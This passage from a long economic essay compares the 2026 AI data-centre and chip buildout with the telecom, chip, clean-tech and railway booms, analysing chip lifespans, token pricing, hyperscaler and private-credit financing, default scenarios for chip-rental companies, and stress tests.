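A glut also ends sooner when equipment has a short life. Suppose an industry has twice the equipment its customers need, evenly spread in age, and stops buying. If equipment lasts five years, a fifth of it is retired each year, and the surplus is gone in 2.5 years even if demand doesn't grow. If it lasts 25 years, the surplus takes 12.5 years to clear. The market for AI chips may therefore recover from a slump faster than the fibre market did, though after heavier losses.

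The five-year life is disputed. The big cloud companies depreciate their servers over five or six years. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears were overstated.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), by Mihir Kshirsagar, makes the most careful case that AI chips have short lives. Nvidia argues that a chip can move to easier work when it is no longer the best, first from training models to running them and then to general computing. Kshirsagar doubts that enough buyers exist for these older chips. Nvidia was selling over $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, far more than the market for older chips could absorb. A used chip also needs a building, power and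 cooling, and the companies that have these are mostly the ones selling old chips.

Kshirsagar also points to limits on power. Many data centres can draw only a fixed amount of electricity, and new chips do much more work with it. Operators may therefore replace an old chip that still covers its running costs with one that earns more from the same power. As evidence that this was already happening, Kshirsagar cited the fall in H100 rents from over $8 an hour to $2.10 by December 2025. The A100 rented for $1.35. Kshirsagar argued that these prices covered little more than running costs.

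Rents then rose in 2026, including for the A100. Kshirsagar had proposed using rents to test how long chips stay useful, and by that test the evidence now favours longer lives. SemiAnalysis reports that the H100 can still be the best value for training models, which keeps demand high. But rents also rise when new chips are scarce, so an old chip may be valuable only until the shortage ends. Digital Citizen concludes that the rents support the case for longer lives but don't settle it, partly because older chips cost more to power.

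Cloud companies have kept earlier chips in use for many years. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* notes that Microsoft's cloud service retired three Nvidia chip models in 2023, seven to nine years after their launch, and another in 2025, after about seven and a half years. Ornn has a commercial interest in chips holding their value. These periods start at launch, so a chip that Microsoft installed two years later was in use for two years less. Nvidia also now releases new generations faster than it did then.

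Data center buildings may also become outdated sooner than their owners assume. Older server racks drew 5–10 kilowatts each, while current AI racks draw well over 100 and need liquid cooling. A building designed for today's chips may need an expensive refit for the next ones. A site's grid connection probably holds its value best, because getting a new one can take years.

Nobody in this dispute thinks an AI chip will last as long as a cable. There is strong evidence that the assets in the AI buildout have a useful life much closer to that of the network equipment of 2000 than to that of fibre.

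### Does cheaper computing help or hurt?

Multiplexing, which let one strand of fibre carry many signals, increased the networks' capacity far faster than demand grew. Cheaper AI computing could also cause capacity to outgrow demand unless it attracts enough extra use. If the price halves, use has to double for revenue to stay level. Traffic on long-distance fibre did not grow enough to make up for falling prices. A carrier whose prices fell by two-thirds in a year while its traffic doubled kept about two-thirds of its former revenue.

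AI developers usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Exponential View's June report put the price of a million tokens at about $17 in 2023 and $2 in 2026, while use grew about fourteenfold in a year. It also reported that a 10% price cut typically raises use by 12–18%.

If a 10% price cut raises usage by 12%, revenue rises by less than 1%. If it raises usage by 18%, revenue rises by 6%. Over the whole fall in price from $17 to $2, revenue would grow by 18% in the first case and to about 3.4 times its starting level in the second. Revenue has recently tripled in a single year, so price cuts explain only part of the growth. Better models that people can use for new tasks probably explain most of it. If those improvements slowed, price cuts alone would produce weak growth. Some of the evidence on price cuts also comes from Google and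 OpenAI, which sell tokens.

Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, starts from similar facts but reaches a gloomier conclusion. The price of a token had fallen by 98% by August 2025, but the cost of running AI applications had risen about tenfold in two years because a typical business query grew from fewer than 220 tokens in 2021 to about 22,000. Storm thought customers would not pay these higher costs, but Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 suggests many do. Storm and Exponential View agree that cheaper tokens have led to much more computing. Long-distance carriers had hoped for a similar response to lower prices and did not get it.

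Efficiency gains from software and from new chips affect owners of installed chips differently. Better software lets those chips do more work, as multiplexing did for old fibre, while better chips compete with them, much as cheap silicon panels competed with Solyndra's.

If new software let existing chips do 20 times as much work and use kept growing fourteenfold a year, the growth would absorb the extra capacity in little more than a year. If use only doubled each year, that would take more than four years, most of a chip's working life. So far the AI boom has been the opposite of the fibre boom in this respect, but there are only about three years of data.

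### Who pays

The telecom builders raised money from outsiders while their industry's profits were falling, whereas the largest AI builders are very profitable. Marciniak and CFA Institute both count this among the main differences between the two booms.

The difference is shrinking. Van Nieuwerburgh groups Oracle, a software company that now rents out data centres, with the four largest cloud companies. The five spent $97 billion on capex in 2020 and will probably spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a slightly lower projection from Arete Research. Oracle is the most exposed. In the year to mid-2025 its capex was 46.5% of its revenue, a higher share than WorldCom reached at any point in the 1990s, according to Fox.

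Some of the debt is now outside the companies' own accounts. Hyperion, the Louisiana data-centre project that Meta shares with Blue Owl's funds, borrowed $27 billion against assets worth about $30 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. Its debt was about 90% of its value, compared with 25% for Meta. Meta has agreed to rent the site under five successive four-year leases and can leave at the end of each. If Meta leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference.

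Meta's balance sheet shows neither the future rent nor the guarantee. The venture pays 6.58% interest, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably pay on its own bonds. The difference comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, and Meta in effect pays it through its rent to keep the borrowing off its books. The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets.

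Hyperion's lenders are still much safer than Winstar's or Global Crossing's were, because a rich company is responsible for the rent. Lenders to chip-rental companies have less protection. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all their loans, to AI-related companies, a category that also includes cloud and data businesses.

Strong evidence shows that the big builders' finances were clearly different from the telecom companies' until 2025. Oracle, the chip-rental companies and some separate project ventures are closer to the telecom pattern.

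### Suppliers, customers and the queue for chips

CFA Institute likens AI suppliers' investments in their customers to the loans telecom equipment makers made to theirs. Chip suppliers have also offered customers their own shares. According to Storm, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 10% of AMD for a penny a share. This works like a discount funded by AMD's other shareholders, whose stake in the company shrinks.

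The resemblance to telecom practices is well documented, but the customers differ. Winstar could not pay its interest, while Anthropic takes in billions of dollars every quarter. Anthropic's suppliers still depend on its growth. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has signed about $530 billion of data-centre leases and plans to expand its capacity from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to more than 15 in 2028. Whether the AI buildout leads to similar losses depends on whether a few customers can keep growing.

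Buyers may also be ordering early because they fear shortages. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. In October it raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, citing higher server prices, scarce parts and suppliers that demand payment in advance, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026). The extra ten percentage points amount to about $96 billion, which will buy little extra equipment if TrendForce is right about the causes.

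Paying in advance makes double ordering expensive, so there are probably fewer duplicate orders than in 2000. It also leaves buyers who order too much with the surplus. Warren and Gildea consider it an advantage that builders can still cut orders for chips that have not arrived. But those cuts would only move the loss to the chipmakers, much as order cuts moved it to Solectron in 2001.

The shortage of AI chips and memory is already drawing investment into chip factories. Klein reports that it has led companies further up the supply chain to spend more. Exponential View estimates that memory has grown from about 2% of the cost of a data centre in 2021 to about 18%. Chip plants ordered during the shortage of 2000 opened during the slump that followed, and the same could happen again. The chip boom is the closest precedent here, but the evidence is weak because duplicate orders are hard to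 count until buyers cancel them.

### Commodity prices and Chinese competition

Clean-tech start-ups faced slow science, expensive factories, interchangeable products and few willing acquirers. The leading AI developers already have products that people pay for, so slow science is not a problem for them. A lack of acquirers is not a problem either, since Anthropic's investors can now sell their shares on the stock market. But expensive equipment is a problem for all of these developers, and interchangeable products are a problem for some.

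Wang and Chen argue that the risk differs across the industry. The leading chipmakers earn high profits because few others can make what they sell, while many start-ups that build applications on other companies' models have little to stop rivals copying them. Chip-rental companies may be in the weakest position. An hour on an H100 is much the same whoever owns the chip, so when supply catches up the rental companies will compete mainly on price, as solar panel makers did.

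Chinese developers already sell much cheaper models than American developers do. In late 2025 Storm put the price of a million tokens at 14 cents for DeepSeek's R1 and $7.50 for OpenAI's o1. At those prices, a news site that processed 500 million tokens a month would have paid $70 a month for R1 and $3,750 for o1. Airbnb, DoorDash and other American companies now use Chinese models because the models are cheap and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

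This competition has not yet wrecked American developers' businesses, though Storm expected it to. Despite lower prices and discounts, Anthropic's revenue rose by more than $5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. Many AI customers will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, whereas buyers of solar panels mostly want the cheapest watt. American export controls also limit the chips Chinese developers can buy. Chinese panel makers had no such limit and could build factories as fast as state banks would finance them.

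Leading AI developers are protected from price competition only while their models stay clearly ahead of cheaper ones. Clean tech is a good precedent for chip-rental companies and for developers whose models are no better than free ones, but a poor one for the leading developers. The evidence for this is moderate, because price competition among models is only a few years old.

### The features side by side

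The last column of the table gives the closest precedent for each feature and the strength of the evidence.

| Feature | Telecom and fibre | Chips and network equipment | Clean tech | AI, December 2026 | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.2% of GDP at peak | Part of an IT boom that reached 4.6% of GDP | Under 0.1% of GDP in venture money | About 2.3% of GDP for four companies | The whole 1990s IT boom (strong for 2026, weak for forecasts) |
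| Demand | Most fibre dark | Shortage, then sudden glut | Fast growth at prices start-ups could not meet | Shortage and rising chip rents | Chips (moderate) |
| Asset life | About 25 years | A few years | Specialised factories with little resale value | Chips about 5 years, buildings about 20 | Network equipment (strong) |
| Efficiency gains | Capacity far outgrew demand | New products made old stock obsolete | Cheaper rivals undercut start-ups | Use has grown faster than prices have fallen | None so far (moderate) |
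| Funding | Bonds and shares, with profits falling | Mostly established companies | Venture funds and government loans | Earnings, with growing debt and leases | Telecom for Oracle and chip-rental companies, none for the rest (strong to 2025) |
| Supplier finance | Loans to customers | Equipment makers were the lenders | Not a main feature | Shares in customers | Telecom (strong on form, moderate on risk) |
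| Orders from fear of shortage | Rival builders raced along the same routes | Widespread double ordering | New silicon plants after a price spike | Early orders and payment in advance | Chips (weak) |
| Interchangeable products | Bandwidth | Memory chips | Panels and fuel | Rented chips and ordinary models | Clean tech for part of the industry (moderate) |

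## What the precedents imply for AI valuations and losses

If AI spending ran far ahead of revenue, shareholders in listed companies would lose money first. AI developers that depend on investors' money would then rent less computing. Chip-rental companies would lose income while their loan payments stayed the same, and chip makers would lose orders. Lenders would learn later how much they had lost, and investors in venture funds would probably learn last.

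Several of these losses could arrive together, because the companies finance each other. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), an International Monetary Fund article, describes a review of 14 circular deals since 2023. The deals exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, or about 68 cents of funding for every dollar of promised sales. If one of the customers failed, a supplier that had invested in it would lose both the sales and the value of its shares in that customer.

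### When a chip-rental company cannot pay

A hypothetical company buys $10 billion of AI chips with $3 billion from shareholders and a five-year, $7 billion loan at 9%, paying about $1.8 billion a year in interest and principal. The chips bring in $4 billion of rent a year and cost $0.8 billion to run, which leaves $3.2 billion, about 1.8 times the annual loan payment. The table shows how falling rents would change this ratio, and how much less margin the company would have if it had borrowed at 15%.

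| Change in rents | Left after running costs | Multiple of loan payment at 9% | Multiple of loan payment at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.2 billion | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| −20% | $2.4 billion | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| −35% | $1.8 billion | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| −40% | $1.6 billion | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| −60% | $0.8 billion | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After a 40% fall the company cannot pay, although its customers still pay three times what the chips cost to run.

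The lenders might still lose little if they accept $1.6 billion a year, which would repay them in full with interest in just under six years, provided the chips keep earning that long. If they seize the chips and sell them, a buyer who wants a 20% yearly return over five years would pay about $4.8 billion. The lenders would then lose almost a third of their money, and the shareholders would lose everything. The buyer could cut rents by another 15% and still earn 9% a year, and the lower rents would push other indebted owners towards default.

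Long contracts delay the shortfall. If customers had signed for three years at the old rent, the company would collect $4.2 billion over that time after paying its lenders, far more than it needs to cover a later shortfall of $0.2 billion a year. It would fail only if it had already spent that cash, but fast-growing companies usually have spent it on more chips.

### Rents in late 2026

Suppose each chip cost $40,000 to buy and install. The invented company then owns 250,000 chips, earns about $1.83 an hour on each, and can pay its lenders until rents drop below about $1.19 an hour. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rents would have to fall 57% from there before the company missed a payment.

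That is a large fall, but not unheard-of. H100 rents dropped by almost three-quarters before they recovered in 2026. A lender who seized chips near the bottom and sold them immediately would have missed the recovery.

The median advertised rent for an H100 in the same week was $3.53, 29% above the transaction index, though it came from only 36 listings. An owner or lender who values chips at advertised rents could therefore overstate the income from them.

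Newer chips cost much more to rent. In the week to 28 November, the implied rent of Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 rents also rose. One week's change could be noise, but these prices show no sign of a collapse like the one in bandwidth prices after 2000.

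Lenders were still nervous about CoreWeave. It had about $50 billion of debt in October, and its bonds had fallen far enough to yield 15–16%, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). Insuring $100 of its debt against default cost about $12 a year. If insurers expected to lose $60 of that $100 in a default, the price implies a roughly 20% chance of default each year. They probably expected a lower chance, since they also charge for bearing the risk.

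CoreWeave's balance sheet explains some of investors' worry. *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026) puts its liabilities at $87 billion and its equity at $4 billion, so writing down its assets by less than 5% would wipe out the equity. The nearest precedents are the carriers that borrowed to build networks, such as Winstar and Global Crossing. But CoreWeave has much more income than Winstar had, and chip rents were rising when its bonds fell, so investors seem to have worried more about unfinished projects and the cost of new loans than about empty data centres.

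### Lenders and the railway bonds of 1873

AI-related borrowing reached $680 billion in the first ten months of 2026, five times its 2023 level, according to a CNBC figure that Thoelcke cites. WorldCom's creditors are the most familiar precedent for today's AI lenders, but American railways relied on debt even more heavily. Ahamed (2026) reports in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that bonds financed more than three-quarters of the railway boom. Within two years of the crash of 1873, a third of all railway bonds had stopped paying interest.

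The Bank for International Settlements estimates that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies. If a third of that defaulted in a similar failure today and lenders recovered 36 cents on the dollar, as WorldCom's did, they would lose roughly $43 billion, less than 2% of all private credit. That would hurt particular funds badly but would not threaten the whole market. The investment firm Carlyle estimates that private credit could eventually finance about $1 trillion of AI infrastructure, in which case the loss would be $213 billion under the same assumptions. Carlyle advises limiting how much any fund lends to the sector before the buildout speeds up further.

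Data-centre loans also carry refinancing risk. Banks often fund construction and expect long-term lenders to replace them when a data centre opens. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) warns that a sharp cut in AI spending, combined with tighter credit, could prevent this refinancing. It reproduces a July 2025 Morgan Stanley estimate that data centres would cost $2.9 trillion through 2028, with hyperscalers' cash covering $1.4 trillion and private credit another $800 billion. Hyperscalers have raised their spending plans a great deal since then, so the amount that needs outside money is probably larger.

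### AI developers and chip makers

AI developers most resemble the dot-coms, which also needed investors to cover their losses. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss exceeded its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it depends on raising money, as Amazon did in 2000, but in far larger sums. Anthropic is safer because its operating losses are small and it has recently sold shares, but its $146.6 billion of cash and available credit would cover only 16% of the spending it has committed to.

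Ahamed thinks one of the original AI start-ups could run out of money before it meets its investment goals. That would also hurt the companies contracted to supply it, since a ten-year commitment to buy computing is worth only what the customer can pay.

Cisco is the closest precedent for chip makers. It had more orders than it could fill a few months before its bookings fell by 30%. Nvidia and its rivals may be even more exposed to a pause in growth, because so few of their sales replace old chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the chips sold five years ago have, in total, about 1% as much computing power as those sold this year, so replacing them would take only a few days of production.

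This exaggerates the danger a little, because companies short of electricity may replace chips early. But a year without expansion would be disastrous for chip sales, even if every existing data centre were full.

### What hyperscalers can absorb

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta resemble the profitable technology companies of 2000, whose shareholders lost heavily while the businesses survived. Ten hyperscalers depreciate their buildings and equipment over about seven years on average, and the IMF has estimated how much damage they would suffer if the average useful life were actually three years.

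The companies' fixed assets equal 46% of their yearly revenue. Depreciating them over three years instead of seven would raise the yearly expense from 6.6% of revenue to 15.3%. The IMF estimates that operating margins would fall by just over 9 percentage points. If the companies then borrowed all the money to replace the assets, their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion, and insuring it against default would cost about 0.6 percentage points more.

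These companies could afford the higher interest. Even if the extra 0.6 percentage points applied to $1 trillion of debt, it would cost $6 billion a year, about two weeks of Alphabet's operating profit. The IMF calls the problem a business risk and not, for now, a threat to financial stability.

The exercise gives buildings the same three-year life as chips, which is severe, but it also leaves revenue unchanged, which is mild and matters more. It therefore tests the effect of assets ageing early, but not the shortage of customers that ruined the fibre carriers. The assets-to-revenue ratio dates from the end of 2025 and has probably risen since. In the IMF's harshest case, where fixed assets equal a full year's revenue, the new investment uses up all of the operating profit.

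Oracle is less able than the others to absorb losses. In the quarter to August 2026 it spent $28.5 billion on capex, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and its free cash flow was negative $5.4 billion. It owed $117.7 billion in long-term debt and paid $1.4 billion of interest in the quarter, 55% more than a year before. Thoelcke expects that a shortfall in demand would lower share prices at Alphabet and Meta, whose cash flow could cover it, but thinks the balance sheets of Oracle and CoreWeave look most like a telecom carrier's.

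### Venture funds

The venture funds that began in 1999 and 2000 are a warning for today's venture investors. American venture funds gained 26.1% after fees in the year to March 2026, according to Cambridge Associates' *US Venture Capital Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026). The same money invested in the Nasdaq Composite on the same dates would have gained 25.4%. Over three years, the funds returned 11.0% a year against 21.5% for the Nasdaq, so their investors did not do especially well in the early years of the AI boom.

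Over 25 years the funds trail the matched Nasdaq investment by 3.1 percentage points a year, and the slow markdowns of 2001 probably explain some of the gap. The calculation uses the funds' stated value in March 2001 as the starting investment. By then managers had cut their valuations by only a small fraction of the Nasdaq's fall, so the funds started from an inflated value and the index from a depressed one. An investor who bought into an existing fund at its stated value in 2001 would have had the same disadvantage, and so would probably anyone who buys a stake in a venture fund that way after AI shares fall.

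### How quickly the losses would show

Markets price more of the AI industry daily than they did most private technology companies in 2000. Anthropic, CoreWeave and SpaceX have listed shares, and CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed levels within a week in October. But OpenAI is still private, so funds that own its shares could be as slow to mark them down as funds were with start-ups in 2001.

Private credit funds are even slower to record losses, because many of their loans never trade. A lender who lets a struggling borrower pay later, as in the invented case, may avoid recording a loss at all. Allowing the delay is sometimes the right decision, but it also makes the fund's stated value unreliable when investors most need an accurate one.

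Slow markdowns can cause runs. Suppose a private credit fund values its loans at $10 billion when they are worth $8 billion. Investors who own a fifth of the fund withdraw at the stated price and take $2 billion in cash. The remaining investors' stakes are still stated at $8 billion, but the loans behind them are worth $6 billion, so they have lost 25% instead of 20%. Each investor therefore has a reason to withdraw before the markdown.

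Jay Cooke's bank failed in 1873 from a more extreme form of the same weakness. Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific railway but raised only $14 million, and he lent the railway his depositors' money, which they could demand back at any time. Private credit funds can refuse withdrawals, which protects them from failing as Cooke's bank did. By the spring of 2026, Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had limited withdrawals, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. Those limits applied to private credit in general and do not show that AI loans had gone bad.

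American regulators began pressing for better valuations in the autumn. On 28 September the SEC told companies to be rigorous in valuing assets linked to private credit and to disclose their methods, according to *SEC urges rigor as private credit market expands* (Volkova, 2026). A week later, *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was asking Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks how they valued such loans, how much they had lent and how good the collateral was. The question about collateral matters most for loans against chips, since the gap between advertised and actual rents shows how much estimates of the chips' value can vary.

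### What official stress tests assume

Central banks and the IMF test whether banks could survive a bad scenario, but they have mostly built their scenarios around wars, trade and inflation. In its October 2026 test, the IMF found that banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would have less capital than the rules require, up from 18% a year earlier. Vamvakidis and Wu still call the system resilient overall. They recommend capital requirements and limits on how much banks lend to AI, private credit and similar sectors.

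An earlier IMF exercise comes closer to modeling an AI slowdown. In its April 2026 downside scenario, the war in the Middle East drags on, financial conditions tighten by about 1.1 standard deviations, and worldwide credit growth slows to its average before the AI boom. The scenario lowers the IMF's estimate of the following year's global growth in the worst 5% of cases from about 0.75% to −0.5%. That would be a serious recession by global standards, but the scenario combines several shocks, so it doesn't show how much an AI bust would contribute.

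The Bank of England's 2026 stress test scenario for banks assumes that world trade breaks apart, inflation soars and British output falls sharply (Lyon, 2026, *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*). In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was also testing private markets and considering a separate test of AI's effect on finance.

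In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was now more likely to spread to another, though it found that spillovers between markets had been limited so far. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee kept a 13% capital benchmark for major banks while planning to lower some minimum requirements, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The Bank evidently does not yet see AI debt as a reason to make banks hold more capital.

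### Where value might last

Owners of power supplies and sites are in a strong position, because their assets outlast several generations of chips and are hard to copy. The IMF puts the wait for a grid connection at two to seven years, which the utilities and infrastructure funds that Nandlall imagines buying after a crash would skip. That advantage would shrink if data centres stopped expanding, because the queue for connections would shorten. Ahamed notes that much of the investment in the railway boom went into thinly populated states with too little traffic, and the IMF reports that data-centre use already varies widely between markets. I expect sites near existing customers to hold their value and remote ones to depend on the next boom.

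Buyers of bankrupt capacity did very well with Iridium and Global Crossing, but buyers of distressed chips would have much less time to profit. The buyer in the invented case pays 48% of the original price. If each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year, a rival can buy the same capability new for 51% of the original price two years later. The advantage that lasted for decades with fibre would therefore be gone in about two years. Buyers would also compete with hyperscalers that have money to spend, whereas in 2002 most of the natural bidders for fibre were in financial trouble. Buying distressed data centres looks better than buying distressed chips, unless the chips are almost free.

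The best-supported view is that the benefits of AI will go to businesses that use cheap computing, but it is also the hardest view to invest in. Nordhaus found that customers get nearly all the benefit of innovation, and the average price of paid AI use fell 39% between October and November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). But a company's rivals get the same discount, so competition may pass the savings on to their customers. Investors would also have to pick the winners, which would have been hard to identify from share prices in 2002.

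The leading AI developers have the fastest-growing revenue, and many customers pay extra for better models, but their valuations may still be too high. Anthropic's valuation at its flotation was $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors want a return of 10% a year for five years, and the company then has a 25% profit margin and trades at 20 times earnings, its revenue would have to reach about $480 billion. That is seven times today's rate and requires growth of 48% a year. Anthropic grew that much in the third quarter alone, so the target isn't absurd. But the calculation assumes that the company issues no new shares, and a 25% margin would be hard to earn if prices kept falling as they did in November.

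Finally, a general bust may not happen, because revenue may catch up with the spending. Warren and Gildea estimate that it must grow 64% a year to do so. Spending on paid AI models rose 8% in November, down from 40% in October but still a pace of about 150% a year. Paid use rose 79% in the month, and chip rents also rose, which would be unusual in a glut.

The main argument against this view is that growth can fade faster than companies can cancel their orders. Two months are too few to establish a trend, and three in four of the comparable booms in Gildea's count ended in a bust. Revenue could also catch up without making up the losses of people who bought at the highest prices, as happened at Cisco. For chip owners, the outcome would depend on timing. Ahamed expects AI to survive a crash as the railways did, and estimates that the crash of 1873 set the American rail network back by half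 a decade. After a delay that long, most AI chips would be near the end of their working lives, whereas a railway would still be usable.
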